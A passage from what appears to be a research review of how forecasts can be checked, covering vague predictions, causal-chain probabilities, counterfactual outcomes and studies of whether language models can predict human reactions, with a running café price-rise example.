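4. The researchers calculate accuracy as they would for ordinary numerical forecasts.

The raters settled whether 187 of the 237 events (79%) had happened, but by a lenient standard, since one rater's answer was enough if the other did not know. When both gave an answer, they agreed 79% of the time. For example, the researchers extracted from an estimate on Iraq the forecast that Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish group's safe haven in the north of the country. Three readers interpreted the document as giving this a probability of 30%, 50% and 70%, respectively. One rater later reported that it had happened, and the other that it had not.

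The averages across readers were fairly informative. Of the 51 events to which readers gave a probability of about 90%, 41 (80%) happened. The same forecasts looked poor on other measures. For example, readers gave events that did not happen an average probability of 52%. Lehner and colleagues attribute this to writers leaving out obvious forecasts and preferring to describe likely events over unlikely ones. A short report on hard questions can therefore look less accurate than a long one with many easy forecasts, even if its author is just as skilled.

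Some forecasters defended imprecise language to Lehner and colleagues, saying that strict definitions would stop them from expressing what they mean. One document predicted that Iran would end up "backing down" over its nuclear programme. This conveys that Iran would accept something it did not want, which a forecast about, say, the number of centrifuges might not. The objection has some merit, and it applies equally to a forecast that the café's regulars will resent a price rise. But a writer can keep the imprecise phrase and add an event that would count as an example of it.

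Vague words can also leave the reader with a worse probability than the one the analyst had in mind. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of the Canadian research and found that accuracy fell substantially when readers had to interpret the verbal probabilities themselves. They therefore recommend stating probabilities as numbers. They add that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy.

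### Why the percentages should not be averaged

Several of these studies contain a figure of about 44%, which makes them look more alike than they are.

| Study | What 44% refers to |
|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues | Predictions that could not be audited, as a share of all predictions |
| Wood and colleagues | Predictions found accurate or nearly so, also as a share of all predictions |
| Buckley | The average accuracy of selected numerical predictions |
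| Mandel and Barnes, 2017 | Forecasts that could not be coded, as a share of all forecasts |
| Kannan and colleagues | Claims on which the best model agreed with the annotators |

A high value is bad in the first and fourth rows and good in the others, so the average of all five, which is also 44%, is meaningless.

Even the shares of predictions that could be checked cannot be meaningfully averaged, because the studies used "checkable" to mean different things. It meant that auditors could compare a prediction with what had happened on the site, that the wording of a company's claim allowed a test, or that researchers could turn an analyst's words into a number. A single claim can meet one of these definitions and not another. In the IPO study, the checkable share could be 85%, counting claims whose wording allowed a test, or 70%, counting claims that received a verdict.

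The studies also selected predictions in different ways. Wood and colleagues included vague predictions in their total, while Buckley removed them first. Kannan and colleagues chose filings likely to contain lofty language. The intelligence studies used whatever the analysts had decided to write about. In 2014, Mandel and Barnes compared their analysts favourably with the experts in an earlier project by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) replied in *Judging political judgment* that they were worried about "apple-orange comparisons". Researchers had written the questions for Tetlock's experts, while the analysts chose their own.

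The number of predictions can make these results look more certain than they are, because many predictions came from the same project or filing. The 865 environmental predictions came from 28 projects, about 31 each, so if one developer kept no monitoring data, dozens of predictions could be uncheckable. The 1,000 company claims came from at most 50 filings. Pooling the studies and weighting them by number of predictions would wrongly treat each prediction as a separate piece of evidence.

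A developer who wants to know how much of a simulator's output can be checked would do better to count the checkable claims in a sample of it, with a separate count for each reason a claim can't be checked: missing records, vague wording, or a deadline that hasn't passed.

### Predictions written by a model

The problem of vague wording carries over most directly to consequence simulators. A language model can write "some regulars may drift away" as easily as a consultant can, and a lenient judge will reward both. But wording is easier to fix in a model, because a developer can require every forecast to include a number, a deadline and a result that would count as failure, and can reject those that don't. The simulator could also store a probability with each forecast, as the Canadian analysts did in their internal drafts, and, unlike their finished reports, show it to the user.

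It would also be sensible to hide the forecast from the person or model that establishes what happened, following the separation of roles used by Lehner and colleagues. They expected forecasters to remember a "fair chance" as a high probability if the event had happened and as a low one if it hadn't. The wording of a stored forecast doesn't change, but a judge who reads it after the event can still interpret it generously.

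Missing records are likely to be a bigger problem for personal advice than for any of the predictions in these studies. Public companies have to file annual reports, and wars and elections make the news. But someone who follows a chatbot's advice to confront a relative creates no record of the result, and if the developer asks users six months later, some won't reply. The share of predictions about personal advice that can be checked may be well below the 56% that Wood and colleagues were able to check with site visits and interviews.

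The accuracy figures don't carry over to a simulator. The Canadian analysts were specialists who consulted colleagues, and their managers reviewed each forecast. Mandel and Barnes suggest that having to defend their work to sceptical readers made them careful. A simulator's forecasts get no such scrutiny unless its developer builds in something similar, and these audits don't show that a model that writes like an analyst forecasts as well as one. The company results are even less relevant, because a company can open the ten shops it promised, while a simulator has no influence over the regulars.

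A prediction about the effects of advice can be checked only if someone follows the advice. This caused little trouble in the environmental audit, where the projects had permission and the auditors could compare each prediction with a real site. Chatbot users, however, may ignore the advice. If 1,000 people receive a forecast, 300 follow the advice and half of those outcomes leave a usable record, the developer can check 150 forecasts. Those 150 people may also differ from the rest, for instance because the advice suited them better. Even a complete record of what happened to them would not show whether the advice was good, since that depends on how they would have fared without it.

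## Forecasting and simulation experiments: later outcomes and long causal chains

Auditors could not check many old predictions because the wording was vague. Forecasters can avoid this by agreeing beforehand which result would count as a yes, where it will appear and by when. Language models can now do much of the work of writing such questions, and researchers have used the questions to test whether sub-questions make a forecast more accurate. Researchers can test predictions about software faster, because they can run a changed program and immediately see what the change did.

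### Turning a vague prediction into a question

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, describe a system that writes questions about the future and later finds the answers. It works as follows:

1. The system starts from a text, usually a news article.
2. A language model with web access drafts up to seven questions from the text. Each draft has a clear subject but is too loose for anyone to settle.
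3. The model rewrites each draft with exact dates, thresholds and sources.
4. Separate checks rate the question's quality, its clarity, and whether a model could find the answer automatically. Only questions with the top rating on all three go forward.
5. The system removes duplicates.

The system drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts, of which 1,499 (11%) were kept. One was whether the United Nations would count at least 2,170 lorries collected from Gaza's border crossings in December 2025, an average of 70 a day. This wording specifies the source, the month and the amount, which a question about whether "more aid" would get through leaves open.

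The questions concerned the last months of 2025, and the system looked for the answers in January 2026. Three search agents based on Gemini 3 Pro answered each question, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave another opinion when they disagreed. An expert forecaster then worked through 100 of the questions by hand, taking 13 minutes each on average. The expert annulled three (cancelled them without an answer) because the necessary data were unavailable. The system had annulled only one of these three and had answered two other questions wrongly. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the questions need annulment and that the system resolves about 5% wrongly. Because there were so few errors, the plausible ranges are wide, at 1% to 8% for annulments and 2% to 10% for wrong resolutions.

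These rates are low partly because the fourth step removes questions that would be hard to resolve, such as one about a small café's sales. The system also had trouble establishing that something had not happened. The Gemini agents gave the wrong answer on whether the US government would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list, because they relied on search results. A lack of results doesn't show that the list stayed the same.

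### Whether sub-questions improve a forecast

Bosse and colleagues used 500 of the questions to test whether breaking a question into sub-questions improves forecasts. In one condition, GPT-5 researched each question and Gemini 3 Pro turned the research into a probability. In the other, a model first wrote three to five sub-questions. GPT-5 researched and forecast these too, and Gemini 3 Pro also received that research and those forecasts. The sub-questions improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132 (lower is better).

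The evidence for a real improvement is suggestive but not strong. When Bosse and colleagues resampled the questions 10,000 times, the forecasts with sub-questions scored better in 94.4% of the samples. They call the improvement significant, but a conventional two-sided test would require about 97.5%. 500 questions are barely enough to detect a gap this small. Suppose every event has a 70% chance of happening, one forecaster always says 70%, and another always says 60%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.22, a gap about as large as the one in the experiment. The gap on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so it takes about 340 questions for the average gap to reach twice its standard error.

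The set-up also favoured the sub-questions. GPT-5 researched them two days after the main questions, so it could read later news, and it did more research in total. A fairer comparison would have had GPT-5 do the same amount of extra research on the main questions, on the same day it researched the sub-questions.

The Brier score can be divided into three terms, which give a clue to what changed:

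$$B = \text{calibration error} - \text{refinement} + \bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$$

Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies, and refinement measures how well the forecasts separate events that happened from events that didn't. The symbol $\bar{o}$ stands for the share of events that happened. With sub-questions, calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, but refinement also fell, from 0.091 to 0.083. The sub-questions seem to have brought the probabilities closer to the actual frequencies without helping the model tell which events would happen. If so, a developer might get the same benefit more easily by adjusting the model's probabilities to fit its past record.

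### When splitting helps people to estimate

Psychologists had tested decomposition on people long before. Instead of guessing how many coffees a city drinks in a year, someone can multiply estimates of the number of residents and the cups each one drinks. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, expected this to help mainly with very large, uncertain numbers. They asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities, some directly and some in parts. The table shows the typical factor by which people were wrong for seven of the ten, where 1 is a perfect estimate.

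| Quantity (for the US unless stated) | Direct estimate | Estimate in parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Area in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Number of presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |

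Splitting an estimate into parts helped with five of the six very large numbers but made the estimates worse for three of the four small ones. The Argentine case went badly because people were as unsure about each part as about the total, so multiplying only added error. Errors in the same direction are especially harmful. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, and with ten such parts it is about six times the true value.

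This gives the café owner a reason to split only part of her forecast. She knows her sales, price and costs well, so calculating her current profit from them should be more accurate than guessing it. But calculating the expected fall in sales from the price rise and an elasticity helps only if she can estimate the elasticity more accurately than the fall itself.

A forecaster also has to pick the right parts, and language models seem poor at this. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models predict which factual questions their own forecasts would differ on. The models then made many separate forecasts of 59 college basketball games and 15 events from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. In the main tests, the predicted questions overlapped with the actual points of disagreement less than they would have if the two lists had been randomly shuffled.

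Before one game, for example, a model listed free-throw shooting as a possible deciding factor. But one point on which its forecasts differed was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in a game ten days earlier, a premise claim that anyone could look up. Part of the mismatch may come from the instructions, because the model was asked in advance for uncertainties that could change the winner, and later for factual premises in dispute. Comparing forecasts also misses any mistake they all share. Still, the result suggests that a developer should generate several predictions, compare them, and check the facts on which they disagree.

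### Plausible mechanisms and actual events

A model may be able to describe how something could happen but not predict whether it will. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested this with 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. For each advance, they wrote up to four kinds of question: whether it would happen by a given date, which of four methods would achieve it, how the model would solve the problem, and when the advance would become public.

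GPT-5.4 picked the right method in 79% of multiple-choice questions about advances that became public after its training data ended, where guessing would give 25%. It was right 49% of the time about whether an advance would happen, and none of the six models did better than 53%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.4's own solutions scored 5.0 out of 10 overall but only 3.3 for resemblance to the method that had worked. The multiple-choice question is easier partly because its premise is that the advance will happen.

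The yes-or-no result probably exaggerates the weakness. Wu and colleagues made the false claims by altering real findings. In one pair about painkillers, GPT-5.4 rejected the real finding as too new and specific to expect, and accepted the altered version. Rejecting the real finding was wrong, but the reasoning was sensible because most findings described that precisely never appear. The model also scored only about 50% on advances from before the end of its training data, so the difficulty is not only in predicting the future.

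The models also predicted that advances would come later than they did, with median errors from 4 to 26 months. The choice of events explains at least part of this. The dataset includes only advances that had happened by March 2026, so it excludes any slow project that a model correctly predicted would succeed in 2029.

Wu and colleagues also gave people and GPT-4o, a much older model, the same evidence about 100 advances in AI. People answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 52.5% correctly. Participants were told to skip any advance they recognised, though some may have half-remembered the results. The comparison suggests that better forecasts than GPT-4o's were possible from the same evidence, but it doesn't show how current models compare with people.

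A consequence simulator might therefore produce a convincing explanation of how a price rise would drive regulars away, yet be poor at predicting whether they will leave. A judge should not raise the probability of an outcome just because the explanation sounds right.

### The arithmetic of a causal chain

Remote consequences usually depend on several causal links. The probability that all of them hold is

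$$P(A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_n) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_n \mid A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_{n-1})$$

where each factor is the probability of a link given that all the earlier ones have held. If every factor is 0.9, ten links leave a probability of only 0.35. The same arithmetic makes a strict checker reject many true claims that have several parts.

| Probability of each link | 3 links | 5 links | 10 links | 20 links |
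|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 51% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Small errors in the links have large effects at the end. Few forecasters could say whether a link has a 90% or a 95% chance of holding, but over ten links the difference is between 35% and 60%. (How much a remote effect should matter morally, once someone has estimated its probability, is a separate question.)

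The formula is correct, but people often put the wrong numbers into it. The forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination in 2016, and gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to under 2%. *The multiple stage fallacy*, a post later shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, was written after Trump had passed four stages. At that point, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 74%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* argues that a candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than expected, so the later stages should get higher probabilities. One surprising election can't prove that such estimates are generally too low, but it shows how the mistake arises.

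Correlation can make an enormous difference. If all that a judge knows is that each of ten links has an overall probability of 0.9, the probability that all ten hold could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9. Suppose that conditions are favourable 80% of the time, when each link has a 98% chance of holding, and unfavourable the rest of the time, when each has a 58% chance. Each link still has an overall probability of 0.9, but the chance that all ten hold is now

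$$0.8 \times 0.98^{10} + 0.2 \times 0.58^{10} \approx 0.65$$

which is almost twice the 0.35 for independent links. Correlation can also lower the answer, if success at one stage makes the next one harder. A café's higher profit might attract a competitor, for instance.

The number of stages also matters, because people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. A stage with a 90% chance can be split into three smaller stages with a chance of about 96.5% each. Someone who never goes above 90% will give each smaller stage 90%, which brings the original stage down to 73%. By adding stages, a writer can make almost any outcome look unlikely.

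An outcome may also be reachable by several routes. If three independent chains each have a 35% chance of leading to it, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.35)^3 \approx 0.73$$

Adding the three probabilities would give an impossible 105%. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, another post on the same forum, warns that listing many routes to an event and slightly overestimating each can make the event look likely. People also tend to find a detailed story more believable than a bare claim, although each added detail can only make the story less probable.

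A judge can catch some of these errors without waiting for the outcome. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and a chain cannot be more likely than its least likely link. Consistent forecasts can still all be wrong, but *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that training for consistency lowered a forecaster's Brier score from 0.152 to about 0.137 on questions with known outcomes.

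It also helps to check the early links in a chain. The Forecasting Research Institute tested "conditional trees", in which experts write questions about nearer events whose answers would be informative about a distant outcome, in this case the risk from AI. If a chain has ten links, each with a 90% chance of holding, the chance of reaching the end rises from 35% to 59% once the first five have held. If an early link fails, the outcome can no longer happen through that chain, and the judge learns this long before the final outcome is due.

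### Following a software change step by step

For software, researchers can run the whole causal chain. *CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether models can predict how a small change to a program affects its later behaviour. The tests used six simple services, such as a bank ledger and a shopping cart. A model received the code, the change, and the earlier requests and responses, and had to predict the response to each of 40 future requests. Zhang obtained the correct answers by running the program with and without the change.

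One of the services limits how much each user can request. In one test, the change made it reject any request for an amount of 1, so it rejected three of the 40 requests. Three later responses also changed, but only because those rejections had left the service's counters at different values. A model had to follow a short causal chain to predict those three changes.

The change left 76% of the responses the same, so a program that ignored it would have matched as many responses as the best model in the test. Zhang therefore scored the models mainly on the 2,476 responses that did change, where that program would score 0%. The models made their predictions in three conditions.

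| Model | Shown the correct earlier responses | Shown no earlier responses to the future requests | Shown its own earlier predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 61.7% | 29.0% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 61.2% | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.4% | 25.1% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 54.3% | 23.2% | 24.8% |

Three of the models got 58% to 62% right when they were given the correct earlier responses. Without those responses, all four fell to between 23% and 29%, or to between 25% and 33% when they were given their own predictions instead. Having the correct responses mattered far more than which of these models was used. When a model was given its own predictions, it typically made its first mistake by the second or third request.

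The models' mistakes were clustered, as expected from the objection about correlated links. DeepSeek V4-Flash, working from its own predictions, got 57.5% of all responses right. If its mistakes had been independent, the chance of getting all 40 responses in a test right would have been about one in four billion. It got all 40 right in 3 of the 255 tests, presumably because some tests were much easier than others.

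Stronger systems would probably do better. At least two of the models ran with reasoning switched off, and turning it on raised DeepSeek's score from 62% to 81% with the correct earlier responses and from 25% to 35% without them, though the gap remained large. None of the models could run the code, as a programmer would, but they had all of it, whereas nobody can give a simulator all the rules that govern a person's life. For advice that unfolds over months, it therefore seems wiser to ask the user what has happened so far and forecast again than to rely on a long prediction made at the start.

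### Training on outcomes that software has produced

Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Software World Models*, trained a model to predict a kind of delayed harm. A change to one program can pass all of that program's own tests and still break other programs that depend on it. Their method has three stages:

1. **Explore.** The system saves the state of a group of connected programs, makes a change and records what breaks. It then restores the saved state and tries a different change.
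2. **Learn.** A language model learns to predict which programs each change will break. Its reward depends mainly on how well the prediction matches what happened when the system ran the change, so no human or model has to judge whether the prediction sounds plausible.
3. **Act.** The model predicts the consequences of a new change before anyone makes it. These predictions help to decide which version of the change to use, which programs to update in advance and which to test.

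Because both changes start from the same state, any difference in the results comes from the changes themselves. Ordinary records of a programmer's work show only one change from each state, so they can't separate the effect of the change from the circumstances in which the programmer made it.

The main test used a small coding model with 3 billion parameters. The model lost 0.25 points for each broken program and 0.05 points for each update made in advance.

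| Model | Score, artificial systems | Affected programs it identified | Score, real software libraries | Affected programs it identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.721 | 44% | 0.453 | 28% |
| Adapted Qwen-AgentWorld method | 0.754 | 56% | 0.571 | 45% |
| Software World Model | 0.773 | 59% | 0.613 | 50% |

The training clearly helped on the artificial systems, where all twelve training runs beat the original model. Su and colleagues give no comparable interval for the gain on real libraries, where even the best model missed half the affected programs. They also didn't train a version on similar material without the outcomes, so part of both gains may come from extra practice on software in general.

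Because the predictions are probabilities, they can be used to decide whether to update a program. Updating loses a fifth as many points as letting the program break, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a break exceeds 20%. The probabilities also help decide whether to test first. At a 20% chance of a break, a test is worth up to 0.04 points, but at 90% it is worth only 0.005, because the result would rarely change the decision. A judge of advice could choose which claims to check in the same way. When the penalty for testing is small, checking everything can be better still, and in one of Su and colleagues' comparisons it did better than the learned predictions.

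They also found that a more accurate model doesn't always lead to better decisions. The quality of a model's choices was more closely related to how well it ranked pairs of changes than to its overall accuracy in listing broken programs. Similarly, a simulator used for advice may predict many minor effects correctly and still put the two main options in the wrong order.

### The branch that nobody takes

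Nobody can restore a café or a career to an earlier state and try something else. If $Y(1)$ is what happens when someone follows the advice, and $Y(0)$ is what would have happened otherwise, the effect of the advice is

$$\tau = Y(1) - Y(0)$$

and later observation can supply only one of the two terms. Bosse and colleagues suggest questions of the form "If policy X is enacted, will outcome Y occur?" as future work, because they would help with decisions. But such a question resolves only if the condition comes true, and even then the answer doesn't show what difference the policy made.

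Suppose the café owner raises the price to £3.30 and sells the predicted 176 coffees a day, for a daily profit of £387.20. The forecast was correct, but whether the advice was good depends on the missing term, which is how many coffees she would have sold at £3.00 over the same period.

| Sales per day if the price had stayed at £3.00 | Profit in that case | Effect of the price rise |
|---|---|---|
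| 190 (the weather would have kept people away) | £361.00 | +£26.20 |
| 200 (no change) | £380.00 | +£7.20 |
| 210 (a new office would have brought customers) | £399.00 | −£11.80 |

The till records are the same in every row. When she predicted a gain of £7.20, she assumed, without saying so, that sales would otherwise have stayed at 200, and no later record can confirm that assumption.

Forecasting sites sometimes ask for forecasts both if a condition is met and if it isn't. The post *metaculus introduces new conditional pair forecast questions* gives the example of forecasting a decline at Alphabet, Google's parent company, first if Bing's share of the search market reaches 5% and then if it doesn't. Only one of the two forecasts can be scored, because only one of the conditions will occur. The difference between them may also not be an effect of Bing's growth, since something else, such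 as a mistake by Google, could both help Bing and hurt Alphabet. Similarly, people who follow a piece of advice may do well because they were more determined from the start.

This creates a problem for training a simulator whose forecasts guide people's choices. Suppose option X succeeds 60% of the time and option Y 80% of the time, but the simulator forecasts 60% for X and 10% for Y. Everyone chooses X, and 60% of them succeed. The simulator's record looks perfectly calibrated, although it has steered everyone away from the better option. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) therefore counts a conditional forecast as correct only if it is right both about what people observe and about the conditions that did not occur. Observed outcomes can test only the first requirement.

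Researchers can estimate what would have happened otherwise, but then they are scoring the forecast against another prediction. In *No Note Is an Island* (2026), language models forecast how five policies would affect a Chinese social network's system for adding fact-checking notes to posts. The researchers fitted a statistical model to earlier data to estimate the outcome without each policy, and counted differences of up to 20% as no change. If that model was wrong, a correct forecast could score badly. *What if Tomorrow is the World Cup Final?* (2026) proposes scoring forecasts about an imagined condition on whether they fit that condition and the past data. This measures how plausible a forecast is, which Wu and colleagues found to be a poor guide to what happens.

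Randomly assigned groups provide better evidence. If a developer gives a piece of advice to a random half of a large group of users, the other half shows on average what would have happened without it. Suppose that 30% of the first half follow the advice, nobody in the second half does the same thing on their own, and the first half's success rate is 3 percentage points higher. If the advice made no difference to people who ignored it, it raised the success rate of those who followed it by 3 ÷ 0.30, or 10 percentage points. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) compares AI forecasts of such effects with the results of registered studies and concludes that the forecasts can already be useful. For common advice, such as how to look for a job, a simulator could learn from these averages. But if a particular user left her job because of the advice, the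 averages would not show what would have happened had she stayed.

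## Comparisons with real people: predicting human reactions

Most advice, such as to raise prices or have a difficult talk with a relative, works only if other people react in a certain way. Researchers have tested whether language models can predict such reactions by asking models and real people the same questions. The results range from excellent to barely better than a generic guess, largely because the studies ask models to predict different things.

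| Target | Example from the café | What a prediction has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| The average reaction of a group | How far sales will fall after the price rise | One figure for all the customers together |
| The spread of reactions | How many regulars will carry on as before, come less often or leave | The share of people who react in each way |
| What one named person will do | Whether Anna, who comes in every morning, will still do so next March | That person's own behaviour |

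A prediction can get the average right and the spread wrong. If customers rate the new price from 1 to 5, the average is 3 whether everyone answers 3 or half answer 1 and half answer 5, but in the second case half of the owner's customers are angry.

### Average reactions

Models do best on group averages. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments with 105,165 Americans. In these experiments, researchers show different messages to randomly chosen groups and then ask everyone the same questions. The effect of a message is the difference between the groups' average answers. GPT-4's predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 real ones, and human forecasters did no better.

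A correlation that high means the model mostly put the effects in the right order, but the predicted sizes could still be wrong. Predictions that were all double the real effects would have a perfect correlation of 1. A longer version of the study appeared in *Nature* in July 2026, and a German newspaper report on it, taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, puts GPT-4's predicted effects at about twice the real ones. Human forecasters exaggerated too. Steve Bickley, an economist who wrote a commentary on the study, notes that combined human and model forecasts were more accurate than either alone.

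Exaggeration does little harm when someone only has to choose the better of two messages, but it matters when the decision depends on the size of the reaction. Suppose the true price elasticity at the café is 0.8, so that the price rise would earn the owner an extra £24.80 a day. A simulator that doubled her customers' reaction would put the elasticity at 1.6 and predict a loss of £10.40 a day. The factor of two comes from experiments with written messages, so it may be different for coffee prices.

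*LLMs in the Lab*, a preprint that compared several models with real participants, found that all the models got the direction of the effects right, but the sizes they predicted varied. Gemini consistently overestimated the effects, and Perplexity came closest. A developer therefore can't rely on halving every predicted effect, and would have to measure the factor for the model in use.

Halving a predicted effect also still leaves a false effect when the real one is zero. In *Can AI replace human subjects?*, GPT-4 took the place of the participants in 154 psychology experiments. It reproduced 76% of the main effects, but it also produced a statistically significant effect in 71.6% of the cases where the original study had found none. This may be partly because simulated participants are too alike. A significance test compares the difference between two groups with the variation within them,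 so if simulated participants vary half as much as real ones, the same difference is twice as large relative to that variation.

GPT-4 did worse on interaction effects, where one factor's effect depends on another, and reproduced only 47% of them. An example is the claim that students mind a price rise more than office workers do. Personal advice relies on such claims because the adviser wants to know how a person's case differs from the usual one.

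The choice of model also matters a great deal. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, about the same as the 0.87 for 119 human experts. For GPT-3.5, the previous model, the correlation was 0.07.

Most of these experiments recorded survey answers. Field experiments record what people do in ordinary life, which is more relevant to judging consequences. According to taz, GPT-4's predictions were much less accurate for 15 large studies with field experiments. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports a more favourable result: GPT-4 picked the outcomes of 319 published field experiments with roughly 78% accuracy, though it did worse on studies about gender or in non-Western countries. Picking an outcome is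 probably easier than predicting the size of an effect, which may explain some of the difference.

### The spread of reactions

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested whether models can predict how a group's answers divide among the options. They combined 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and gambles, with participants from more than 130 countries. For each question, a model had to say what share of the group chose each option. The score compares the model's prediction $Q$ with the real shares $P$, and with a uniform guess $U$ that gives every option the same share:

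$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right), \qquad \text{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}|P_k - Q_k|$$

TVD, the total variation distance, is the share of people whom the prediction puts under the wrong option. A perfect prediction scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. (In practice the benchmark averages the denominator over each dataset, to avoid dividing by zero.)

The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most scored below 20, and ten scored below 0, which means they did worse than a uniform guess. Even a simulator that scores in the forties can miss a reaction that affects the decision. Suppose that 70% of the café's regulars carry on as before, 20% come less often and 10% leave, while a simulator predicts 90%, 8% and 2%. The distance is 0.20, compared with 0.37 for a uniform guess, so the simulator scores 45. It correctly identifies the most common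 reaction, but it predicts that fewer than one of 40 regulars will leave, when four do. If each of the four used to buy a coffee a day and the sales forecast had not already accounted for their leaving, the owner would lose £8.80 a day in profit. That is more than the £7.20 a day she gains at an elasticity of 1.2, but less than the £24.80 she gains at 0.8.

These models date from early 2025 or before. Within each family, larger models scored higher, so current models may well do better. Extra reasoning time did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower with it, at 39.5, perhaps because people often answer such questions without thinking much.

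Training a raw language model to be an assistant has a mixed effect on this task. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after this training. It raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone agreed, but the benefit shrank as opinion became more divided, and the trained models did worse than the raw ones on the most divided questions. The benefit disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, on a scale where 0 means everyone gives the same answer and 1 means the answers are evenly split. For a yes-or-no question, 0.8 corresponds to a split of roughly 76 to 24. Assistant training rewards a single best answer, so it plausibly narrows the range of answers a model predicts.

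Running the same simulator a hundred times does not restore the lost variety, because every run draws on the same narrowed range. Asking an assistant model for percentages ("60% will stay, 40% will leave") works better. Hu and colleagues found these percentages clearly more accurate than the probabilities the model assigned to each answer.

Training on human behaviour is another possible remedy. In 2025, Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a set of Llama models further trained on a large collection of psychology experiments. Centaur scored 8.5 on SimBench, above the raw model it started from but well below an ordinary assistant version, which scored 16.6. It kept the raw model's ability to predict divided opinion, while the assistant version improved mostly on questions where most people agreed. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri,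 Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On unseen studies, predictions matched the distribution of people's answers 36% better than before the training. These results suggest that data on real reactions help, but that the gains may not extend far beyond the kind of study in the training material.

Particular groups are harder to predict than whole populations. SimBench scores fell by 1.2 points when questions specified the respondents' gender, 5.0 when they specified political views and 9.9 when they specified how religious the respondents were. Hu and colleagues chose the questions on which groups differed most, so the usual drop is probably smaller. But they could test only one trait at a time, because too few respondents shared any combination of traits. A customer such as Anna has a religion, political views, an income, an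 age and many other traits that no survey asks about.

The models also predicted opinions better than choices. They did relatively well on attitude surveys, and worse when people had to choose between gambles or decide whom a self-driving car should spare. A simulator may therefore predict whether regulars will complain about the new price better than whether they will pay it.

### One named person

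A digital twin is a language model that answers as a particular person, using what that person has told researchers. DAPLab, a laboratory at Columbia University, helped to build over 2,000 twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions each. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Tianyi Peng and colleagues asked the people and their twins new questions and compared their answers on 164 outcomes. The correlation between twin and person was only 0.20. According to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a news summary of the published version, the twins were only slightly more accurate than a generic chatbot persona given no information about the person.

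If forecasts correlate with outcomes at $r$, the typical error of the best linear forecast is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the error from using the group average alone. For $r = 0.20$ this factor is 0.98, so 500 answers from a person reduced the error by about 2%. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because people do not always give the same answer to the same question. More information also did not always help. DAPLab reports that richer descriptions of a person pushed the twins' answers in a progressive direction.

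Peng and colleagues also mention a more encouraging result: twins based on interviews with 1,000 people reached a relative accuracy of 85%. Relative accuracy is the twin's success rate divided by the rate at which people reproduce their own earlier answers. If people repeat their answers 80% of the time, for example, a relative accuracy of 85% means the twin matches them 68% of the time. This result can't be compared directly with a correlation of 0.20, because the two measures can differ widely on the same data. When 68% of people answer yes to a question, a twin that always answers yes is right 68% of the time, even though its answers don't distinguish one person from another.

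This is also why success with averages does not carry over to individuals. Person $i$'s reaction $Y_i$ is the group average $\mu$ plus a personal deviation $d_i$:

$$Y_i = \mu + d_i$$

Averaging the reactions of $n$ people largely cancels their individual deviations $d_i$, and what remains shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 people, it is about a tenth the size of a typical individual deviation. A model can therefore predict the average almost perfectly without knowing any of the deviations, but a prediction about one person must account for that person's full deviation. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* (2026) reports that GPT-4 predicted the average answers before anyone had responded. The researchers warned that this revealed little about individual differences.

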